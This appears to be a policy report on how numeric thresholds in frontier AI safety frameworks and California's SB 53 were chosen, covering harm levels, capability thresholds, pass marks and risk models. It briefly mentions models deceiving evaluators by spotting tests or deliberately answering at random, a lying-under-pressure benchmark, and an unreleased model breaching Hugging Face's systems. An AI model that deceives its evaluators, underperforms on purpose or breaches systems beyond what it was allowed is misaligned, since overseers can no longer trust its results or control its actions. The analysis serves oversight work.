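# How the numeric thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks were chosen

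## What the thresholds are and which of them are numbers

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes about its most capable models, known as frontier models. It names the abilities the company considers dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for them and what protections it will add if a model has them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies began writing these policies voluntarily. Lawmakers now refer to them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

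A framework's thresholds are the points at which the company has to test further, protect the model better or stop. Most are described in words, but some are numbers: a fourfold increase in training compute, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, one forbidden answer in twenty, fifty deaths. The companies have published reasons for some of these numbers but not for others. The difference is easy to miss because the numbers all look equally exact, and readers may assume that somebody calculated them.

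### How a framework works

Under these frameworks, if a model can do a certain thing, the company must have certain protections in place. Anthropic's first policy was the clearest example. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the mitigations Anthropic would need at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not put those mitigations in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. This approach is appealing partly because people who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will appear can still agree beforehand on what to do when it does.

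OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same logic at two levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level when it published this version, so the framework requires it to halt further development at that level until it has.

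Anthropic has since loosened the "then" half of the rule but kept the "if" half, the list of thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that the world may be less safe if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on.

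### Who has one

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind's first version dates from 17 May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. That month, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later.

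METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most useful overview of the policies and quotes them side by side. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe protections for deployed models. Nine set capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not), nine state when or how often the company will test, and eight name conditions under which it would halt development.

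The documents have kept changing since then. Google DeepMind announced its third version in September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) and issued version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Elon Musk's xAI issued a framework in August 2025 (xAI, 2025), a revision dated 30 December 2025 (xAI, 2025) and a text that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026), and the three contain quite different numbers.

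Law is one reason for the revisions. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI now keeps a second document for these purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

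### Four places for a number

A number can enter a framework in four places:

- The harm level is the number of deaths or the amount of damage from which an event counts as catastrophic or severe.
- The capability threshold is the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.
- The pass mark is the score on a test that the company takes as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold.
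- The testing interval is how much time may pass, or how much effective compute may grow, before the company must test a model fully again. Effective compute means training compute adjusted for better algorithms and methods, so that differently trained models fit on one scale.

OpenAI's rules for biology show how a capability threshold is meant to follow from a definition of severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. One route by which a model could contribute to harm on that scale is terrorism by non-experts using existing biological agents. A model therefore reaches the High capability threshold if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against a baseline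 of unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

Nobody can measure that ability directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests as proxies. They cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea through acquiring materials to release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a pass mark that OpenAI sets in advance. If a model reaches it, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. The 2025 version doesn't set a testing interval in terms of compute. OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, along with other systems that might plausibly cross a threshold. Its first framework also called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

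The pass mark and the testing interval depend on each other. A model that scores just below the mark may keep improving until the next full test, so the mark has to be set below the dangerous level by a margin called the safety buffer. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model could reach a critical level between two assessments, and it may test more often if progress has made the buffer too small. With a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval, both figures that Anthropic has used, a model that narrowly passes could grow fourfold before its next test and still have a buffer of 1.5 times.

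In principle, one could start from a number of deaths and work down to a test score. OpenAI's framework gives the number of deaths, but it describes the capability threshold in words and includes no values for the indicative thresholds, so an outsider cannot check whether the score follows from the number of deaths.

A fifth kind of number, the risk threshold, would connect the others by setting the maximum tolerated chance of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators use such thresholds to limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, explains why AI developers mostly do not. Developers lack historical data, AI systems may fail in ways nobody has seen, and their interactions with society are hard to model. Compute is easy to measure but a poor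 guide to danger. Capability thresholds are the compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and are easier to measure than risk.

### The inventory

The table lists the main numbers from four developers and the date of the document each appears in. If a number is no longer in force, the last column gives the date of a later version that omits it, which may not be the first version to do so.

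| Developer | Kind | Value | Date | Replaced or gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Harm level | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | April 2025 | |
| OpenAI | Harm level, for legal purposes | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident | May 2026 | |
| xAI | Harm level | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | August 2025 | December 2025 |
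| xAI | Harm level | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Capability threshold, AI research | A new model generation in one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, kept up for several months | April 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Capability threshold, AI research | Double the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation | July 2026 | |
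| Anthropic | Capability threshold, AI research | Models can replace all research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5 | July 2026 | |
| xAI | Pass mark | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | August 2025 | June 2026 |
| xAI | Pass mark | Dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of lying under pressure | August 2025 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Safety buffer | Sixfold | September 2023 | October 2024 |
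| OpenAI | Testing interval | More than twofold growth in effective compute | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Testing interval | Sixfold growth in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | May 2024 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Testing interval | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of improvements after training (earlier three) | October 2024 | February 2026 |
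| xAI | Testing interval | Full risk assessment at least once a year | June 2026 | |

Many of these numbers are no longer in force. All three companies that measured intervals in compute have dropped them. The remaining intervals are measured in calendar time, with a yearly assessment at xAI and a Risk Report every three to six months at Anthropic. The capability thresholds that still include numbers all concern AI research.

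The two xAI pass marks also differ in kind from OpenAI's indicative thresholds. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what an adversary could get out of it. The xAI figures limit how the model may behave at release, so they test safeguards and honesty more than ability.

### Why most thresholds have no number

Except for those on AI research, the large developers' capability thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while most companies do not. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in a passage METR quotes, saying they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while risk assessment is still at an early stage. Numbers sometimes appear in footnotes. One Anthropic threshold concerns models that can substitute for one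 of "a small number" of world-leading weapons specialists, and a footnote suggests that this group has hundreds of members.

Thresholds for cyberattacks are stated almost entirely in words. Google DeepMind has a single level, at which a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model reaches OpenAI's High level when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". None of the three cyber tiers in OpenAI's legal framework contains a figure, although OpenAI describes them as a system that "seeks to quantify" capabilities. Anthropic's current list of four thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks.

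When a threshold is stated in words, people have to judge whether a model has reached it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of test results. A numeric threshold would still have required some judgement, because even a doubling of progress means little until someone decides what to measure and which earlier period to use as the baseline.

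### Four grades of justification

The reasons behind a number can be sorted into four grades, by how much of the reasoning an outsider could retrace.

A number is *derived from a risk model* if the developer lays out the steps from an AI model's ability to real-world harm, estimates a probability or quantity for each step, and computes the threshold from those estimates. For example, a pass mark on a test would qualify if the developer had estimated how much each extra point adds to the yearly chance of an attack, and set the mark where that chance reaches a stated limit.

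A threshold is *calculated from measured trends* if it follows by arithmetic from how fast something has been growing or improving. OpenAI's threshold for AI research is progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, with four weeks given as an example. This implies that the same progress took about twenty weeks in 2024, but the choice of one fifth does not come from any trend.

A number is *taken over* if the company adopts it from an earlier document or another field. In December 2025, for example, xAI replaced its own harm level with the one in California law.

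The last grade, *set by judgement without a stated reason*, covers figures such as the 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 in xAI's framework.

A company has not derived a figure if it only explains why it moved the number up or down, or if it has a risk model but doesn't use it to set the number. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had pushed its teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, which is a reason for a longer interval but not for choosing six months over five or eight. The risk models in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) cover the severity and likelihood of scenarios, but their stated purpose is to guide testing.

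### What the public record contains

The first source of evidence is the policies themselves, especially their footnotes. OpenAI's harm level and the statutory definition that xAI adopted are both in footnotes. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives the arithmetic for a doubled rate of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate brings two years' worth, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

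Anthropic's public changelog lists nine versions of its policy and links to a redline, a copy with every change marked, for five of them. It also includes admissions that would not appear in a policy text. Anthropic acknowledges that it once finished its tests three days after the three-month limit, and that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Other evidence comes from system cards (the reports that companies publish about individual models) and from posts by the people responsible for a framework. Filings and other documents for regulators are a newer source. They can explain why one company has two harm levels at once. OpenAI, for example, states that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

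The internal drafts and minutes are not available. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models that the company's thresholds come from. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Records of those discussions could show whether anyone argued for a threefold or tenfold threshold instead of a fourfold one, and why. Without them, we cannot conclude that a company had no reason for its threshold just because it did not publish one.

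## How a threshold can be derived from a risk model, and how far the frameworks do so

To derive a capability threshold, a company decides how much risk it will accept and works out how capable a model can become before the risk exceeds that amount. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have long used risk limits, and researchers have described how AI developers could use them too. None of the twelve companies with frameworks at the end of 2025 had published such a derivation in its framework. Most of the frameworks describe the harm the company wants to prevent, and some describe the steps by which a model could contribute to it, but none states what probability of that harm the company would accept.

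### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, divide the method into three steps:

1. Set a risk threshold, which states how likely a harm of a given size may be.
2. Build a risk model that traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to that harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. This becomes the capability threshold, and the company chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

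To set a risk threshold, a company has to choose a probability and decide which events count, over what period and compared with what. A twelve-month period suits the business calendar, for example, but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The right threshold also depends on how many scenarios it covers. The US rocket-launch industry used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. When it merged them, the single limit became 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. Similarly, an AI company with separate limits for biological attacks and cyberattacks has to make each stricter than a single limit covering both.

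A complete risk model would contain every path to the harm. Listing them all is hardly possible for a technology with as many uses as AI, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. A company can find the critical level of capability by looking at near misses and small-scale harms, extrapolating trends, and varying its assumptions to see how much the answer changes.

They want the result to help set the capability threshold, but not to determine it alone. A company might keep a threshold that looks too lax given its estimates because the capability brings large benefits, or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates.

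When companies wrote their frameworks, they mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. OpenAI's 2025 rules for biology still give no probability for the harm.

### Precedents in aviation and nuclear power

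In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

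Most industries use risk limits directly. A company estimates the risk of a particular activity, compares it with the limit and adds safety measures if the estimate is too high. US nuclear regulators also use their limits indirectly, to judge whether power plants in general need a new safety requirement. This is the closest precedent for deriving a capability threshold, which is also a general rule. An AI company works out the risk once, then only has to test whether each new model has reached the capability.

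According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have set their risk limits by reviewing what other industries or countries did and copying it. Some looked at the risks people already accept when they drive a car, and few systematically compared costs and benefits. Maritime regulators tried to, but they relied on aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue could miss much of the benefit of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances.

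Many regulators have settled on the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree far less about accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treat a yearly probability of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are one in a billion and one in 100 billion, which are 100,000 times stricter.

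Even in nuclear power and transport, somebody had to choose or copy the top-level number. A derivation still depends on that judgement, but it puts the judgement in one visible place, where people outside the company can dispute it separately from the engineering.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works and where it is fragile. Suppose people make N attempts a year at a certain kind of mass-casualty attack, and each attempt has probability p of succeeding without AI. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then N × p. When N × p is small, it approximately equals the probability of at least one successful attack in a year.

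Now suppose an AI model multiplies each attempt's chance of success by u, its uplift. The expected number rises to N × p × u, so the model has added N × p × (u − 1). If the company tolerates at most d extra attacks per year, the condition is:

N × p × (u − 1) ≤ d, which means u ≤ 1 + d / (N × p)

Let d be 0.001, or one extra attack in a thousand years. If people make one attempt every ten years and 1% of attempts succeed, N × p is 0.001 and the permitted uplift is 2. If they make one attempt per century with the same success rate, N × p is 0.0001 and the permitted uplift is 11.

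A model that makes attackers five times as likely to succeed would therefore need stronger safeguards in one case but not the other. The two cases differ only in how often people try, which the company can't measure by testing the model, so it could measure uplift perfectly and still not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. Governments are better placed to estimate the number of attempts because they hold intelligence about malicious groups, while companies know what their models can do.

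A rarer attack permits more uplift because d limits the absolute increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues defend that choice by pointing out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The formula also assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. If a model also multiplies the number of attempts by a, the limit applies to the product a × u. If the limit is 2, a model that doubled the number of attempts would reach it without making any attacker more competent. A test that measures only how well participants perform with the model's help would not detect the increase in attempts.

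A derivation is therefore likely to give a range rather than a single number. If N × p could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.001, the permitted uplift is between 2 and 11, and a cautious company would choose 2. That choice might restrict a useful model that was safe enough. The company also has to judge how to weigh that error against allowing a model that was too dangerous, because the formula doesn't settle this.

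### Proposed limits for AI

Some researchers have proposed a value for d. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, compared Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance and recommended limits based on those in other industries. An earlier survey of such limits found that the maximum tolerated probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 0.01% to 0.00000001% per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adopted the highest limit in 1991 and later reduced it tenfold. The lowest comes from Czech rules for hazardous facilities and may be unrealistic for many of those facilities.

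The researchers, who work at the think tank IAPS, applied this range to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are risk tiers with matching protections. A company would choose a figure from the range, and a model would reach ASL-4 if its risk before safeguards exceeded that figure. The limit for ASL-3, the tier below, would be 100 times lower, so a company that chose 0.01% for ASL-4 would use 0.0001% for ASL-3. This gap is also borrowed from regulators, who generally set the "broadly acceptable" level of risk about 100 times below the maximum.

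Anderson-Samways and colleagues call these suggestions tentative and want a government or industry body to settle the figures. The highest limit in their range is a million times the lowest, but they thought Anthropic's thresholds were probably looser than even the highest. Anthropic had provisionally placed ASL-4 at the point where AI becomes the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI equals all other risk. They cite an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that, without AI, the yearly probability of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths is above 1%. A model that added this much risk would add a hundred times what the most tolerant limit allows.

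They also object to Anthropic setting any threshold relative to the existing risk. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before ASL-4 applied. Less scrupulous companies could also pick whichever estimate of the existing risk suited them. An absolute limit would not loosen as the existing risk rose, but companies could still pick convenient estimates, because they usually measure uplift as a ratio and need the existing risk to convert that ratio into extra attacks per year.

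Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, take a different route. Writing from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, they do not propose a tolerated yearly probability, because estimates for rare catastrophes may suggest only "a very broad plausible range". They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, they would treat a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does any of the following:

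- It raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
- It brings non-experts at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

They place these marks at a "substantial" level of help to leave a developer some room before the help becomes "severe". The 25 points roughly match a warning level that Anthropic had used for answer accuracy. They set these margins without reference to a tolerated level of risk.

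Under the formula, a mark that looks conservative on a test can imply a high tolerance for risk, because it is multiplied by the number of attempts. If people attempted one attack every ten years, a model just under Berkeley's 25-point mark could add almost 0.025 successful attacks a year, which is almost 250 times the most tolerant limit in the IAPS range. Staying within that limit would require no more than about one attempt every 2,500 years. The comparison is rough, since the Berkeley marks apply to attacks of any size and the IAPS range to those with at least 1,000 deaths.

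Raman and colleagues give a number and a short argument for one other risk, deception of evaluators. They would treat a model as at risk of this if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time. A model with no such ability would be right about 50% of the time, so 60% suggests that it has some. They have low confidence in the figure because a deceptive model could deliberately answer these questions at random. Their examples of full risk thresholds for misinformation and AI research use x, y and z in place of numbers.

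### How independent graders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed grading of the frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve of them from 0% (practice not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). They weighted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

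The frameworks are weakest in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% in this area. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scores 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others score below 10%. Meta leads because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. OpenAI gives a figure for deaths but scores only 10% on the criterion that also asks for a probability, because it is unclear what chance of those deaths it would accept. Almost every company scores zero for explaining how it arrived at its tolerance.

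*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also covers the later steps of a derivation. The graders looked for evidence that each threshold and its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the tolerance. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, because it gives reasons for matching particular security levels to particular capabilities. Half the companies score 10% or less. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability", but does not seem to connect the result to any scenario.

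xAI's framework from August 2025 is a telling case, because it had both a risk model and numeric thresholds. The SaferAI researchers credit it with the only published risk model in any framework, a description in five steps of how someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. But in a 2025 comparison of frameworks, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that xAI's numbers were not tied to any specific threat scenario or safeguard. The limit of one answer in twenty restricted queries did not come from the five steps.

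The same comparison found no clear mapping from Anthropic's and OpenAI's capability thresholds to particular tests or numbers. Meta's thresholds refer to outcomes, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) considered its trigger for safeguards too high.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The table compares their grades for safety frameworks with SaferAI's earlier scores for risk analysis and evaluation.

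| Developer | SaferAI, risk analysis and evaluation | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | C+ |
| Meta | 27% | C- |
| Anthropic | 21% | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | C |
| xAI | 21% | D |

The rankings differ partly because the 2026 grade also covers identifying risks, safeguards and governance. SaferAI also places Anthropic well ahead of Meta and xAI on safeguards and governance. The two gradings reach similar conclusions about thresholds. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable and tiered by risk.

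These grades have limits. SaferAI gives a company credit for having a threshold, even one that is too high to catch a dangerous model. It also compares a young industry with nuclear power and aviation, so a low score partly reflects the industry's age. SaferAI helped write G42's framework before grading it, and it assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. These limits do not weaken the main finding that none of the twelve frameworks contains a tolerated probability of harm, because checking this takes no fine judgement.

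### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Developers reply that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well enough, which is why the Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds for now. It accepts that a risk threshold is most directly linked to harm in society and might be a better basis for decisions once robust methods exist. It also thinks many parties should be involved in deciding how much risk is acceptable, since that involves difficult trade-offs between values.

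Koessler and colleagues agree with much of this. They call unreliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. The disagreement is about whether a company should write down a tolerated level of risk today and use it to help set its capability thresholds.

Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Stating the limit in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would show whether a company is much stricter about biology than about cyberattacks. There is also a good argument that companies cannot avoid deciding how much risk to accept, because they accept some each time they release a model. A capability threshold without a probability does not show how much.

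However, a company under commercial pressure could keep the same limit and bias its risk estimates downwards, and the resulting number would look more scientific than it was. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring the materials or releasing the agent, so that no one person controls the overall estimate. Regulators could also check the estimates.

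In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for several kinds of risk, including chemical and biological weapons. It kept a list of the capabilities that worried it and shared it only with selected organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic promised in the policy to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but gave no figure.

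Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, mainly because it thinks one company cannot keep the risk low while others carry on. GovAI reports that Anthropic also argued that the old thresholds gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one, because crossing one would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that assess both the overall risk and the part that its own models add, called the marginal risk.

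A limit on marginal risk addresses the point about other developers, because d in the formula is already the risk that one model adds. But if ten developers each allowed one extra attack per thousand years, together they would allow one per hundred years. Raman and colleagues also warn that if each developer compares its new model only with the models already available, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

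The estimates for biology span wide ranges. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidental releases from laboratories would cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, with up to 80 million deaths. The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 23, and other researchers heavily contested the assumptions behind them. The table below puts these figures and the Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate into the formula. The laboratory figures cover accidents rather than attacks, so they are only stand-ins for an uncertain baseline.

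| Estimated frequency without AI | Permitted uplift if d = 0.001 | Permitted uplift if d = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 100 years (bioweapons disaster) | Below 1.1 | Below 1.01 |
| Once in 560 years (laboratory accident, high estimate) | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| Once in 13,000 years (laboratory accident, low estimate) | 14 | 2.3 |

If d is 0.001, the estimates could justify almost any threshold from a barely measurable improvement to a fourteenfold one, which supports the developers' case. If d is 0.0001, the most tolerant limit in the IAPS range, none of them would justify allowing an uplift above 2.3. Estimates this poor can still rule out some thresholds, but only once a company has said how much risk it accepts.

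Cyberattacks pose a different difficulty, because the inputs to the risk model can change within months. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Any earlier estimate of how many attackers could afford such work would now be far too low. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a cyber risk threshold in which X stands for the amount of economic damage and Y for the permitted increase in its likelihood. A company that chose values for X and Y would also have to decide how often to recalculate the capability threshold derived from them.

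## Deaths and dollars: the level of harm that counts as catastrophic

Several companies and the State of California have in effect set a number for how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not for how likely that harm is allowed to be. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, while California law starts at 51 people killed or seriously injured. No calculation behind either figure is known.

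### OpenAI's two harm levels

In December 2023, OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". It didn't say how many people counted as "many" or why it had chosen that dollar figure. It called the capability levels in the same document "speculative" and expected to refine them as research progressed.

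In April 2025, OpenAI replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people killed or gravely injured and kept the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. This time it explained its choice in a footnote, saying that it had set "a high bar" so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work also covers many smaller harms. This explains why the threshold is high, but not why it is thousands of people rather than tens of thousands.

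OpenAI uses the harm level mainly to decide which dangers the framework covers. It tracks a field of capability, such as biology, only if the field meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and the relevant capability must be measurable. The harm must also be impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that could help kill 500 people at a time, but never thousands, would not qualify. The definition treats all harms above the threshold alike, so an attack with 3,000 victims is "severe", as is the release of a new pathogen that OpenAI thinks could kill millions.

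OpenAI adopted a second harm level in May 2026, in a framework it wrote for regulators. That framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. The legal harm level is lower, however, so it covers smaller harms. If the Preparedness Framework's "thousands" of people means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, its level is 40 times the legal one for people and 200 times for money.

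Despite this large drop in the harm level, the capability thresholds in OpenAI's legal framework are no stricter. The middle tier for biology repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, on help for novices, almost word for word, and the top tiers for biology and cyberattacks do the same with the Critical thresholds. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the harm level, they should have become stricter, so we can infer that their wording does not depend on whether severe harm begins at 50 deaths or at thousands.

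The same capability could be the right warning sign for different death tolls, because a novice with a known biological weapon might kill 60 people or 6,000. In that case, the number of deaths doesn't determine the threshold.

OpenAI may change its harm level again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and security, and proposes no new harm level. The company can also act on events much smaller than its current harm level describes. According to the announcement, it paused part of its training for two weeks after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of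 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability.

### How California arrived at 50 people

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or Senate Bill 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's version of the casualty figure mentions only deaths, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would reach the law's figure but not OpenAI's. The difference probably matters little, because OpenAI also states that its legal framework covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

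Legislators started with a higher threshold. The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in the summer of 2025 set it at more than 100 people or $1 billion. When the committee took the bill up again on 11 September, the number of people had dropped to 50. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at that hearing that the Assembly had substantially amended the bill since July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

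The death threshold had probably fallen to 50 before the final amendments. One analysis for the California Legislature already gives that figure while describing a version of the bill in which the Attorney General handled incident reports. In a later analysis, the Office of Emergency Management handles them. It is not known why legislators halved the number of people but kept the billion-dollar threshold.

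Training compute, not the harm level, determines which developers the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also limited its reach by the scale of training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill's requirements as "not onerous", partly because they affected only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train.

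The harm level in SB 53 determines which risks companies have to write about. The law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage those risks, but sets no standard for managing them. This may be why California could choose a much lower figure than OpenAI. Lowering the figure in a disclosure law mostly means more explaining, whereas in a company's own framework it could mean more safeguards or a delayed release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. A low harm level helps with this because it covers more risks, which is a reason to choose a low number but not 50 in particular.

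xAI took its harm level of December 2025 from the final law, and its earlier one, from August, has the same pair of numbers as the summer version of the bill. The August match could be a coincidence, since both numbers are round, but the timing suggests that xAI was already following the bill.

### The exchange rate between deaths and dollars

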